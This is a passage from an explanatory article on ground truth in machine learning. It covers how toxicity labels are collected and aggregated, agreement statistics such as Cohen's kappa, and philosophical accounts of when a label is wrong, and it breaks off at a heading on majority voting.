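# Ground truth and the labelling of human judgements in machine learning

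## How a human judgement becomes a label

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train a model or score its output. A label is a judgement about an item, recorded as one of a fixed set of options. It might record whether a comment is toxic, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which of two answers is better. Some labels come from instruments, but many come from people (called raters, annotators or labellers), who often disagree. How developers collect these judgements and settle the disagreements determines what a model learns and what counts as a mistake in testing.

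*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the term to remote sensing, where it has been used since the 1960s. If an analyst takes a pale patch in an aerial image for wheat, a colleague can drive out to the field and look. What the colleague finds is ground truth in the literal sense, a measurement made on the spot that can correct an interpretation made from far away. In machine learning, the term covers whatever labels a project assumes to be true, whether or not the person who gave them had better access to the facts than the model has. Someone rating whether a comment is rude, for example, reads the same words as the model and usually has no independent measurement to check the rating against.

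### One comment, from question to score

Suppose someone replies to a news article, "Well done, genius. Try reading the article next time." Two well-documented projects show what has to happen before a data set can record whether such a reply is toxic. The first, Civil Comments, is an archive of comments from news sites. Crowd raters judged about 1.8 million of them for Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion. The second is a corpus of Wikipedia discussion comments, built to study personal attacks and described in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016).

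A project begins with a construct, the property its labels are meant to capture. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity for Civil Comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would make someone want to leave the discussion. Wulczyn and colleagues asked more narrowly about personal attack or harassment. The reply about the unread article looks like a mild attack on a person. Whether it is toxic depends on who the "someone" is, which the definition doesn't specify.

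The next step is to choose which items to label. Wulczyn and colleagues first drew Wikipedia comments at random and found attacks in only 0.9% of them, too few to train on. They then added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Attacks make up 11.7% of the finished corpus of 115,737 comments, but that share depends on how the comments were sampled and is not an estimate of how common attacks are on Wikipedia.

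Civil Comments raters chose among "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Most models need a yes or a no, so someone has to reduce the four answers to two. The binary version that *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes groups "hard to say" with "not toxic", so a rater who could not decide about the reply is counted as having judged it not toxic.

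Labels also depend on the wording of the question and of the guidelines that tell raters how to apply it. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. The guidelines for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of Reddit comments, listed kinds of personal attack, including condescension and accusations of ignorance. In borderline cases, a rude comment counted as an attack if it did not engage with the comment it answered. The main annotator worked through about 600 comments an hour, or one every six seconds. Raters for Civil Comments could not have applied the borderline rule, because they saw each comment without the one it replied to.

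Recruitment also affects whose judgements are collected. Wulczyn and colleagues hired raters through the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower, gave each of them ten test questions, and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right. The researchers had fixed the right answers before the raters labelled anything, so a person with a very different idea of an attack could fail for that reason alone. In this case the test had little effect, since it removed only about the worst 2% of contributors. The researchers monitored the rest by making one in ten of the later questions a test question. Teams of specialists rely more on discussion and less on tests.

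Each Wikipedia comment received at least ten labels. The team chose this minimum after finding that more labels improved the result very little. Civil Comments usually has fewer labels per comment, and the number varies more. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people rated the dataset, usually with three to ten people rating each comment but sometimes up to thousands. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report that 66% of the comments they use had four raters.

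Aggregation is any rule that turns several labels for an item into one. Under the usual rule for Civil Comments, a comment is toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". Suppose the reply received one vote for each of the four options. Half of its votes are then for "toxic" or "very toxic", so the data set records it as toxic. If the rule required more than half, the same votes would make it not toxic. More elaborate rules weight raters by their estimated accuracy. Others keep the split as a soft label, so that seven votes in ten for "attack" become 0.7 instead of a yes.

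The rule for turning ratings into a label can change a scientific finding. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment above it is toxic. When they used all of a comment's raters, the reply was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic. When they used one rater per comment, the figure for the same comments fell to 1.63. A single rating is noisier than a pooled one, and noise in the labels weakens any association between them.

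Training then adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where yᵢ is the label's share for option i and ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability. If seven raters in ten saw an attack and the label is the majority's verdict, the loss keeps shrinking as the model's probability of an attack approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is smallest when that probability is 0.7. A model trained on majority labels therefore estimates the chance that most raters would see an attack, while one trained on soft labels estimates the share of raters who would.

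Developers score a model against labels from the same source, on comments they held back from training. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The best model in *Ex Machina* reached 96.6% against the majority labels, and the paper describes it as about as good as three pooled crowd workers at predicting what other crowd workers would answer. The score measures agreement with the crowd, so if the raters shared a mistake, a model would score higher for repeating it than for avoiding it. Borkan and colleagues, who used the Civil Comments labels to test Jigsaw's own toxicity models for bias against identity groups, acknowledge that they assume the labels are reliable and that this assumption can fail. Labels can also outlast the systems they were first used for. Jigsaw's scoring service closes after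 December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but Yue and Vance have already turned the same votes into a test for seven large language models.

### Terrain on Mars and mushrooms in a book

The same is true of labels less contested than "toxic". Högberg and colleagues, who hold that every ground truth is constructed, give two cases about physical things, rock and fungus, in which the list of options still determined what a model could get right.

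*NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network built to map the terrain of possible landing sites for the ExoMars rover. The team trained it on about 1,500 squares of orbital imagery, each 128 metres across, which they had labelled by hand using 14 classes of surface. The network scored 74% on mean intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the hand labels assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. With the 14 classes merged into 5 broader ones, such as bedrock, large ripples and boulder fields, the score was 92%. Högberg and colleagues attribute the second score to a newly trained classifier, but Barrett and colleagues report both scores from the final run of the model, so the 18-point difference came from changing the set of allowed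 labels.

The network had mostly confused neighbouring classes, such as smoother and rougher bedrock. Barrett and colleagues suspect that many of these classes have no sharp border, since one surface shades into the next. Merging them removed the confusion because the network no longer had to tell them apart. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rover. Five classes may be enough for planners who only need to avoid boulder fields and ripples, but if the roughness of bedrock matters for the wheels, the merged map is less useful despite its higher score.

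The mushrooms come from a data set that students have long used to practise classification. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), its 8,124 entries are hypothetical samples of 23 species, described from an Audubon Society field guide, so nobody picked or tested individual mushrooms. The guide sorted species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. Whoever prepared the data merged the unknown species with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but a model that correctly recognised a harmless but unstudied species as edible would be marked wrong. Högberg and colleagues add that the data set did not preserve which species were the doubtful ones, so later users cannot undo the merger. The binary version of Civil Comments instead counted doubtful cases as harmless. Both choices are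 defensible, but each depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the finished label does not record that judgement.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far the labels capture the intended construct. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, if raters are asked to find insulting comments by marking every comment that contains a swear word, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will miss the sarcastic insult "Well done, genius" and wrongly mark the compliment "damn good article".

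Few guidelines are that crude, but raters can share an error in less obvious ways. They may all lack the same information, such as the comment being answered, or come from similar backgrounds and miss the same insult. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures in language research, notes that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Choosing a question because raters agree on it, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, is sensible, but it selects only for reliability. Raters may agree more on an easier question because it is no longer the one the researchers cared about. To establish validity, a project needs evidence other than the raters' judgements, such as a later outcome or a stronger test, and for toxicity it is hard to say what that evidence would be.

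Reliability is easier to measure, so it is what data-set papers mostly report. The plainest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. It flatters them whenever one answer dominates: two people who mark nearly everything "not toxic", without reading a word, will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

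Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the raters labelled independently, each keeping their own overall proportion of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 comments. Both mark 10 as toxic and 80 as not toxic. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater marking five of them as toxic. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater has called 15 comments toxic and 85 not toxic, so by chance both would say "toxic" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both would say "not toxic" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which gives a chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. On a widely used verbal scale from 1977, this is just high enough to count as "substantial" agreement, though James points out that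 no set of thresholds is generally accepted.

Kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item, which is rare in crowd data. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and can count "toxic" against "very toxic" as a smaller disagreement than "toxic" against "not toxic". Its formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues used alpha because their raters had judged overlapping but different sets of comments. They obtained 0.45, which they found to be in line with other crowd studies of online abuse. For two raters with complete labels and unordered categories, alpha and kappa differ slightly because alpha pools both raters' labels before calculating chance disagreement, though James treats the two as equivalent. In the example above, alpha is 0.610 and kappa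 is 0.608.

Kappa tends to be lower when a category is rare. In each row of the following table, two raters agree on 90 of 100 comments and disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of those ten toxic. The rows differ only in how many comments both raters call toxic.

| Both "toxic" | Both "not toxic" | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
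| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.887 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

As toxic comments become rarer, chance agreement approaches 1 and leaves less room for agreement above chance, so the same ten disagreements lower kappa more. This happened in the Reddit study, where the two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments but kappa was only 0.69, the value expected if each had marked about seven comments as attacks.

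Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, whose chance term for two options is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "toxic" marks. AC1 stays high in the table and even rises, but it is not obviously a cure. In the bottom row, the raters called eleven comments toxic between them and agreed on one. If the labels are meant for finding toxic comments, the kappa of 0.11 is the more useful warning. The paradox means that kappas can't be compared across data sets with different shares of toxic items, and that share may depend on how somebody chose the comments, as in the Wikipedia corpus.

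Two sets of labels can have a very high kappa and still support opposite conclusions. Yue and Vance studied how toxicity changes with depth in a thread, and found that by the crowd's majority labels it falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points for each level of reply. They prove that a labeller who flags the same number of comments as the crowd, and whose kappa against the crowd's labels is 0.9, could still find anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Kappa doesn't take into account which comments the labellers disagree on, so a few disagreements in the same direction, on the same kind of comment, can reverse a conclusion.

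### What a disagreement can mean

Kappa also does not reflect why raters differ. The ten comments on which the two raters disagreed might include "Well done, genius".

The rater may have made a mistake. For example, a rater on the four-hundredth comment of the day might read "well done", choose "not toxic" and move on. This is a label error, a label that the rater would withdraw on reflection or that better evidence contradicts. Asking the same rater again, or asking several more people, should expose the error, and the label can then be corrected.

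Raters may also disagree because the item or the question is ambiguous. The reply is banter if the parent comment was a friend's joke, but a sneer if it was a stranger's honest question. Raters who didn't see the parent comment had to guess, and even a careful rater might guess differently on another day. The word "toxic" may also be unclear if the guidelines don't cover sarcasm. Adding raters will not help much in these cases, because it will only give a more exact measure of the disagreement. Showing raters the parent comment or rewriting the instructions might resolve it.

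The remaining possibility is that both raters read the reply correctly and understood the question in the same way, but hold different standards. One thinks sarcasm towards a stranger is rude enough to drive people away, and the other thinks it is how people talk in comment sections. Each would give the same answer next week and could defend it. Neither label is a mistake, so a majority vote only decides whose standard the model will learn.

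Differences between labels that remain after errors are removed are called human label variation. They can come from ambiguity, differing standards or both. Distinguishing these causes from each other and from error takes more than one label per item. Planitzer, Neidhardt and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for 1,983 posts from an older Jigsaw collection and examined the disagreements by hand. They found that five labels per post were enough to capture meaningful patterns and to distinguish more finely between genuine disagreement and error or inconsistency. Nobody can attempt this with a data set that publishes only the majority label for each item.

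## Philosophical accounts of what makes a label true

Suppose two careful raters, Ana and Ben, have read the whole thread around the reply "Well done, genius", and Ana marks it as offensive while Ben does not. Whether they can disagree without either being mistaken depends on what makes a label true. The answer also affects who is qualified to give the label and whether averaging several labels gets closer to the right one.

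### What an objective label would be

Developers often want labels to be objective, but a label can be objective in one sense and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses several senses, including faithfulness to facts, freedom from personal bias, and procedures that leave no room for individual judgement.

A label is objective, in the sense of being faithful to facts, if it correctly describes something that is so whatever anyone thinks. A room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described three steps by which people arrive at the idea of such facts. First, they realise that things cause perceptions by acting on the body. Next, they realise that the same qualities also act on other things and can exist unperceived, so the qualities need not resemble the way they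 look or feel. Finally, they try to describe those qualities from no particular point of view, which Nagel called the view from nowhere. A tumour fits this pattern because it presses on the tissue around it whether or not a radiologist sees it. Offensiveness fits less easily, because it is hard to see what the label "offensive" would describe if nobody could ever take offence.

Even a label for a physical fact can be wrong because of how a project defines the label. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if the image collection held pictures from both before and after the impact. Each impact happened on a definite date, but the catalogue probably lists some recent craters as "not fresh" because no earlier picture of the spot existed.

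Objectivity can also mean agreement between observers. Two people may disagree about whether the weather is chilly, but with working thermometers they will both report 20°C. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* gives an argument for trusting agreement: there are countless ways to be wrong about something, so two people who are both wrong will probably be wrong in different ways. This argument is weaker for yes-or-no labels, which leave only one way to be wrong. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, they are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers, they would be right more than 99% of the time when they agreed. But if they share a bias and always make the same mistakes, they always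 agree and are right only 80% of the time, the same as one rater alone.

Equating agreement with truth also affects which raters look biased. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statistical bias, a systematic distance from the true value, from social bias, which is prejudice against a person or group. If a project treats the average label as the truth, a rater whose labels are consistently far from the average is statistically biased by definition. Yet that rater may belong to the group that a comment attacks and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

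Some philosophers go further and say that objectivity consists in agreement. On a view going back to Immanuel Kant, people know things only as they appear to them, so "objective" can only usefully describe a judgement on which everyone would agree, perhaps under ideal conditions. The qualification matters because, if actual agreement were enough, the Civil Comments raters could never all have been wrong about the same reply, even though they saw it without the comment it answered.

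The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe another ideal, mechanical objectivity, in which a fixed routine replaces individual discretion, so the result does not depend on who carries it out. A program that flags every comment containing a word from a list fully meets this ideal. The historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to such routines when they lack the standing to defend their experts' judgement. Similarly, a crowd-labelling project that hires thousands of strangers relies on test questions and vote thresholds because it has no other reason to trust its labellers.

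But a routine only moves the judgement to whoever writes the rule. The Nixon administration linked US social security payments to consumer prices so that increases would no longer depend on political bargaining. Yet, as the philosopher Julian Reiss has argued, a price index itself rests on the assumption that whatever consumers prefer is better for them.

The early history of the thermometer shows how measurements can agree without being accurate. To check a thermometer, investigators needed another one that they already knew to be right. According to Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, they dealt with this problem by preferring the type whose specimens agreed best with each other, which was the air thermometer. That gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily the one that tracked temperature best. Wulczyn and colleagues did something similar when they chose the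 wording of their question by how well raters agreed on it. The thermometer investigators could assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, but Ana and Ben's case casts doubt on whether a comment has only one degree of offensiveness.

### Hume's qualified judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume tried to show how a judgement can depend on human feeling and still be better or worse than another. He held that beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating a thing, which seems to make all tastes equally good. Yet he also thought that ranking the poet John Ogilby level with John Milton was as plainly wrong as mistaking a molehill for a mountain.

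According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume listed five marks of a good critic: strong sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics, over time and across cultures. If the same standard applied to labels, a comment would be offensive if well-qualified raters agreed that it was, even if most crowd workers did not. Many projects already treat the labels of radiologists or trained moderators as correct and score everyone else against them.

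The standard objection is that the proposal is circular. The philosopher Peter Kivy put the apparent circle like this: good art is what good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, finds that most of the qualities can be identified without circularity. Strong sense and freedom from prejudice can be judged from how someone handles matters of fact, and practice and comparison need only a large and varied supply of works, good and bad. Delicacy, the ability to notice the features of a work that naturally please or displease, is more difficult, because it is hard to tell who has it without already knowing which features those are.

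Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.

Nothing comparable to emptying the barrel can confirm a critic's judgement of a poem. Windsor replies that Hume uses the test of time instead. Some works have pleased people in many countries and ages, and people can see this without first identifying the good critics. They can then derive general rules about what pleases from those works. A person has delicate taste if they can detect, even when faint and mixed with other things, the qualities that please or displease everyone when strong and alone. Such people can judge works as a whole, which the rules cannot do. The argument avoids circularity because it uses lasting works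 to derive the rules, the rules to identify good judges, and those judges to assess other works.

A labelling project can avoid the circle in the same way. It can write guidelines from cases that almost nobody disputes, such as an explicit threat, use the guidelines to select raters, and leave the disputed cases to those raters. The circle returns if the questions used to test raters include disputed cases, because raters then qualify by sharing the opinions of whoever set the test.

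Even without its circularity, Hume's proposal works only if qualified judges reach a stable verdict. Windsor notes that the painter Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-17th century and regained his standing only in the early 20th, so the test of time can give different results at different times. Experts who label data often disagree too. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of only 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides, and Högberg and colleagues note that one radiologist may assess the same image differently on a second reading. In medicine, a biopsy can sometimes confirm a judgement, as the key did for the wine tasters. A slur coined last year has neither an independent check of this kind nor a long record of reactions.

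Hume also wanted critics to set aside their own circumstances, which is an awkward demand for judgements of offence. Windsor suggests that the best judge of a work may be someone who shares its author's manners and opinions, and proposes replacing Hume's single standard with several "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own qualified judges. Fleisig and colleagues criticise machine-learning projects for recruiting people for their training or language skills but rarely for their lived experience. Someone who has often been insulted in a certain way may recognise the insult when nobody else does. That ability looks like what Hume called delicacy, but the personal history behind it could count as prejudice under his criteria.

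Hume accepted that even qualified critics would sometimes differ because of temperament or the customs of their age and country, and he called such differences blameless. Philosophers now use the term "faultless disagreement" for a case in which two people blamelessly differ about the same proposition, though there is a short argument that no such case is possible.

### The argument against faultless disagreement

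Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Some disputes about taste do not qualify because one side has made an ordinary error. For example, someone might think Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. The interesting disputes are those that remain after both sides have corrected such errors.

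The argument that even these involve a mistake needs three assumptions:

- It is true that p if and only if p. For example, it is true that the reply is offensive if and only if the reply is offensive.
- It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.
- Classical logic holds, so the reply is either offensive or not offensive.

Ana believes that the reply is offensive, and Ben believes that it is not. The argument then takes the two possibilities in turn:

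1. Suppose the reply is offensive. Then it is not true that it is not offensive. Ben believes something untrue, so Ben has made a mistake.
2. Suppose the reply is not offensive. Then it is not true that it is offensive. Ana believes something untrue, so Ana has made a mistake.
3. One of these must be the case, so either Ana or Ben has made a mistake, and their disagreement is not faultless.

Nothing here depends on the particular reply or raters, so if the argument works, it rules out faultless disagreement about anything.

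Kölbel considers ways of resisting each assumption. Expressivists hold that value judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, so they would not apply the first assumption to "offensive". If value judgements cannot contradict each other, as A. J. Ayer thought, then Ana and Ben do not disagree. If they can, the argument works without the word "true", using the rule that it is a mistake to believe p if not-p. The philosopher Crispin Wright gave up classical logic instead. But a version of the argument that is valid in intuitionistic logic still shows that Ana and Ben cannot both be free of mistakes, so Wright can only avoid the further conclusion that one of them is mistaken. The remaining responses are to deny that the two raters really disagree, to revise the rule about mistakes, or to accept the conclusion.

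Contextualists deny that Ana and Ben contradict each other. They take "The reply is offensive" to mean something like "The reply is offensive by my standards", just as "I am hungry" is about whoever says it. Both raters can then be right. The main objection is that this removes the disagreement, since each rater is talking about their own standards. Kölbel adds that the account makes it hard to describe a change of mind. Someone who ranks Matisse above Picasso on Monday, then studies more paintings and reverses the ranking on Wednesday, will want to say that Monday's judgement was false. But if it was only about Monday's preferences, it was true. Similarly, a rater who comes to see that a remark was offensive will usually say "I was wrong" rather than "it was inoffensive by the standards I had then".

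Dan López de Sa defends contextualism by suggesting that speakers take it for granted that they have similar standards, which is why they feel that they disagree. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, objects that this places the conflict in what the speakers take for granted and not in the propositions they believe. Other critics point out that people can disagree without ever talking to each other, as raters on a crowdsourcing platform usually do. Still, contextualism is correct for some labels, because a project can ask raters about their own reactions. If the question is "Does this comment offend you?", a yes and a no from different people do not conflict.

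Relativists, including Kölbel, accept that Ana and Ben contradict each other. Ana accepts and Ben rejects the same proposition, but its truth depends on the perspective from which someone evaluates it. Kölbel compares this to the view that a tensed proposition, such as that it is raining, can be true at one time and false at another. Relativists revise the rule about mistakes so that a belief is a mistake if it is not true from the believer's own perspective, and under this rule neither rater need be mistaken. Some disagreements still reveal an error. For example, anyone who has learned to count chairs has also learned that different people's counts of the same chairs should match, so if the counts differ, someone has made a mistake.

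The main objection is that relativism does not make anyone faultless without qualification. By Ana's standards, the reply is offensive and Ben's belief is false. If a false belief is a fault, then Ben is at fault by Ana's standards. Kölbel can reply that Ben has broken no rule, because Ben has to follow only Ben's own standards. Palmira answers that Ben is then faultless because the belief breaks no rule, rather than because it is true.

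Huw Price has argued that people discuss their disagreements because they assume that somebody must be wrong, and that these discussions let them pool what they know. Kölbel accepts this for many subjects but not for all. The people running a labelling project may not know in advance whether Price's argument applies to their subject, and a discussion that seems pointless may reveal that one rater missed sarcasm in the text.

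Absolutists, whom Kölbel and Palmira call realists, accept the conclusion. They hold that the reply is either offensive or not, whatever anyone's standards, so one of the two raters is wrong. The main objection is that this does not explain why people treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty so differently from one about how many people are in a room. Some absolutists answer that a person can be wrong without being to blame. Karl Schafer, for example, holds that people may properly base a belief about a work of art on their own response to it, so two people with different sensibilities can both form their beliefs correctly even though one belief is false.

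That describes a rater who never saw the parent comment and judged sensibly from what was on the screen. It is less convincing for Ana and Ben, who have the same information. Kölbel asks how someone could consider all the relevant evidence, reason without error and still end up with a false belief. Palmira adds that blameless error is not limited to matters of taste. A person whose eyesight a demon had secretly altered would also be blameless in denying that there was a tree outside.

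Palmira concludes that none of these accounts captures every feature that faultless disagreement seems to have. Another approach locates the conflict in what people want rather than in what they believe. Two people who want the only cupcake on the table may share all the same beliefs, but they cannot both eat it. Raters are in a similar position when a platform has to keep or delete a comment. Ana and Ben may each describe their own standards accurately, but the platform still cannot satisfy both.

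### "Offensive" as a thick concept

Most of the examples in this debate concern taste, but "offensive" has more descriptive content than "tasty". Philosophers call it a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, someone who calls Jane courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much. Calling a remark offensive means describing it as likely to insult or upset someone and, usually, criticising it for that.

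Raters can disagree about either part. Ana and Ben might disagree about whether the reply would upset the person it addresses, which they could settle by asking that person. Or they might agree that it would, but disagree about whether this counts against the reply, because that person had been rude first. A single label does not distinguish these cases, since a "no" can mean either that nobody would mind the reply or that its target deserved it. The evaluation may also vary with the setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers think that a thick concept can be favourable in one context and unfavourable in another. A comedian, for instance, may be proud of an offensive joke.

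Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. If they can, a project could ask raters first what a comment is likely to do and then whether that is acceptable, and treat only the first answer as a matter of fact. John McDowell and others hold that a person can apply a thick concept to new cases only by understanding its evaluative point. If they are right, guidelines that list slurs, threats and condescension will help raters with familiar insults, but not with new ones unless the raters also understand why those items are on the list.

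### Perspectivism

The debate within machine learning is more about what to do when labels differ than about truth. Basile and colleagues advocate data perspectivism as an alternative to giving each item a single label and discarding the rest. In its weak form, a project gathers many judgements but may still reduce them to one label, either by majority vote or at a meeting where experts settle on an answer and everyone can state their view. One weak method asks at least twelve raters and keeps an item only if its majority is statistically significant. With exactly twelve raters, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a majority of at least ten to two. In the strong form, the project keeps all the labels and uses them to train or test the model.

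Basile and colleagues argue that a majority label makes the larger group's opinion look like objective advice, and that disagreement contains useful information about borderline cases. They place tasks on a spectrum according to how much people's judgements coincide, rather than sorting them into objective and subjective ones, and they regard the two ends as abstractions that no real task reaches. They acknowledge that keeping disagreement in the data requires more raters, that standard training methods may not suit such data, and that a model's performance is harder to judge without a single answer.

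Neither form of perspectivism is a theory of truth. An absolutist could keep every label as evidence about one right answer, and a relativist could take a majority vote because a platform needs one decision. This is why perspectivists have trouble saying when a label is wrong. Basile and colleagues expect that some of the labels they would keep come from error, inattention or negligence, and they list telling these apart from real differences of view as an open problem. Their spectrum, which ranks tasks by agreement, does not help, because careless mistakes lower agreement just as sincere differences do.

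Fleisig and colleagues think that perspectivism will be of limited use until it has better ways to check quality. Projects have traditionally used agreement to catch spam and carelessness, so a project that welcomes disagreement needs some other check. It can look at how long raters take or whether similar labels go together, or include control items so clear that the researchers assume nobody could reasonably disagree about them. Using control items is sensible, but it means accepting that some labels are wrong whatever the rater's perspective.

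### The construction thesis

Högberg and colleagues focus more on whole data sets than on single labels. They argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing which sources to trust, which categories to allow and who will apply them, and that other choices would have produced a different ground truth. A model's reliability is therefore "situated", meaning it holds only in a given context. In one of their examples, undocumented processing had made public MRI data artificially easy to work with. When researchers applied a model to newly collected MRI data, its performance dropped by 47%.

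They consider the objection that data sets are not constructions but the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that changing any of the steps, choices or people involved would have led to a different data set, and that anyone who ignores this will find it harder to think of better choices. Another objection treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor who records facts without interpreting them. They answer that medical experts differ from each other and from their own earlier assessments. They also reject the idea that more data would solve the problem, because a larger data set still depends on choices, even if it may help a model perform well in more settings. They respond to the complaint that documenting these choices is too much work by saying that people need the documentation to use a data set properly.

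The reply about natural facts is the weakest. A data set that could have been different can still represent facts. The team that mapped terrain on Mars could use 14 classes or five, but labelling a boulder field as bedrock would be wrong either way. The argument does support the narrower claim that a label is right or wrong only given a set of categories, and that the categories may suit one purpose and not another. Högberg and colleagues seem to accept that labels can be wrong in this way, since they attribute some of the variation between raters to errors from inattention or lack of expertise.

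### When a label is wrong

On every account, a slip of the finger can count as an error, and on most, so can a misreading that the rater would withdraw. The accounts differ on the original case, in which Ben knows everything that Ana knows and stands by the label. An absolutist can say that Ben is simply wrong. A relativist will say that Ben is not wrong from Ben's own perspective, and a follower of Hume will say that the answer depends on whether Ben is a qualified judge.

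Perspectivism and the construction thesis both allow for wrong labels, but neither provides a standard for identifying them. Perspectivists give reasons not to call a label wrong merely because most raters chose another, while Högberg and colleagues give reasons to doubt that being in the data set is enough to make a label true. To decide whether a label is true, a project needs some other standard, such as the facts about the comment, the project's guidelines, or what the rater would say on reflection.

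Whether to average depends on the same question. Averaging can cancel raters' mistakes if there is one right answer and the mistakes are independent. If raters hold different standards, an average only describes how common each standard is among the people the project hired. The table below applies each account to the sentence "This comment is offensive". Thick concepts have their own row, although they are compatible with most of the other accounts.

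| Account | What "this comment is offensive" means | What would make the label an error | Does averaging raters make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to facts (absolutism) | The comment is offensive whatever anyone's standards | The comment is not offensive, even if every rater thinks it is | Yes, if raters do better than chance and err independently |
| Agreement between observers | Observers agree, or would under ideal conditions, that it is offensive | It departs from the shared judgement | Yes, as a measure of the shared judgement |
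| Fixed procedure | The comment meets the conditions in the rule | Someone misapplied the rule | Only if the rule calls for it |
| Hume's qualified judges | Qualified judges would jointly find it offensive | It departs from their joint verdict | Only among qualified judges |
| Contextualism | The comment is offensive by the rater's own standards | The rater misreports or misapplies those standards | Only to describe how many people find it offensive |
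| Relativism | The comment is offensive, which can be true from one perspective and false from another | It is false from the rater's own perspective | Among raters who share a perspective; otherwise only as a description |
| Thick concept | The comment is likely to insult or upset someone, and this usually counts against it | The rater is wrong about the likely effect or, on some views, about whether it counts against the comment | More clearly for the description than for the evaluation |
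| Weak perspectivism | Left open; the final label sums up several views | Left open; being in the minority is not enough | Yes, after the project has gathered a range of views |
| Strong perspectivism | Left open; each label records one rater's view | Left open; a slip that the rater would withdraw is the clearest case | Not as a replacement for the separate labels |
| Construction thesis | The comment belongs in the category that this project calls "offensive" | It does not fit the project's own categories | Sometimes, as a choice that the project should document |

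## Statistical models that infer an answer from several raters

If a question has one right answer, a group of raters can be more accurate than any of its members. The size of the improvement depends on how the raters make mistakes and how the project combines their labels.

### Majority voting

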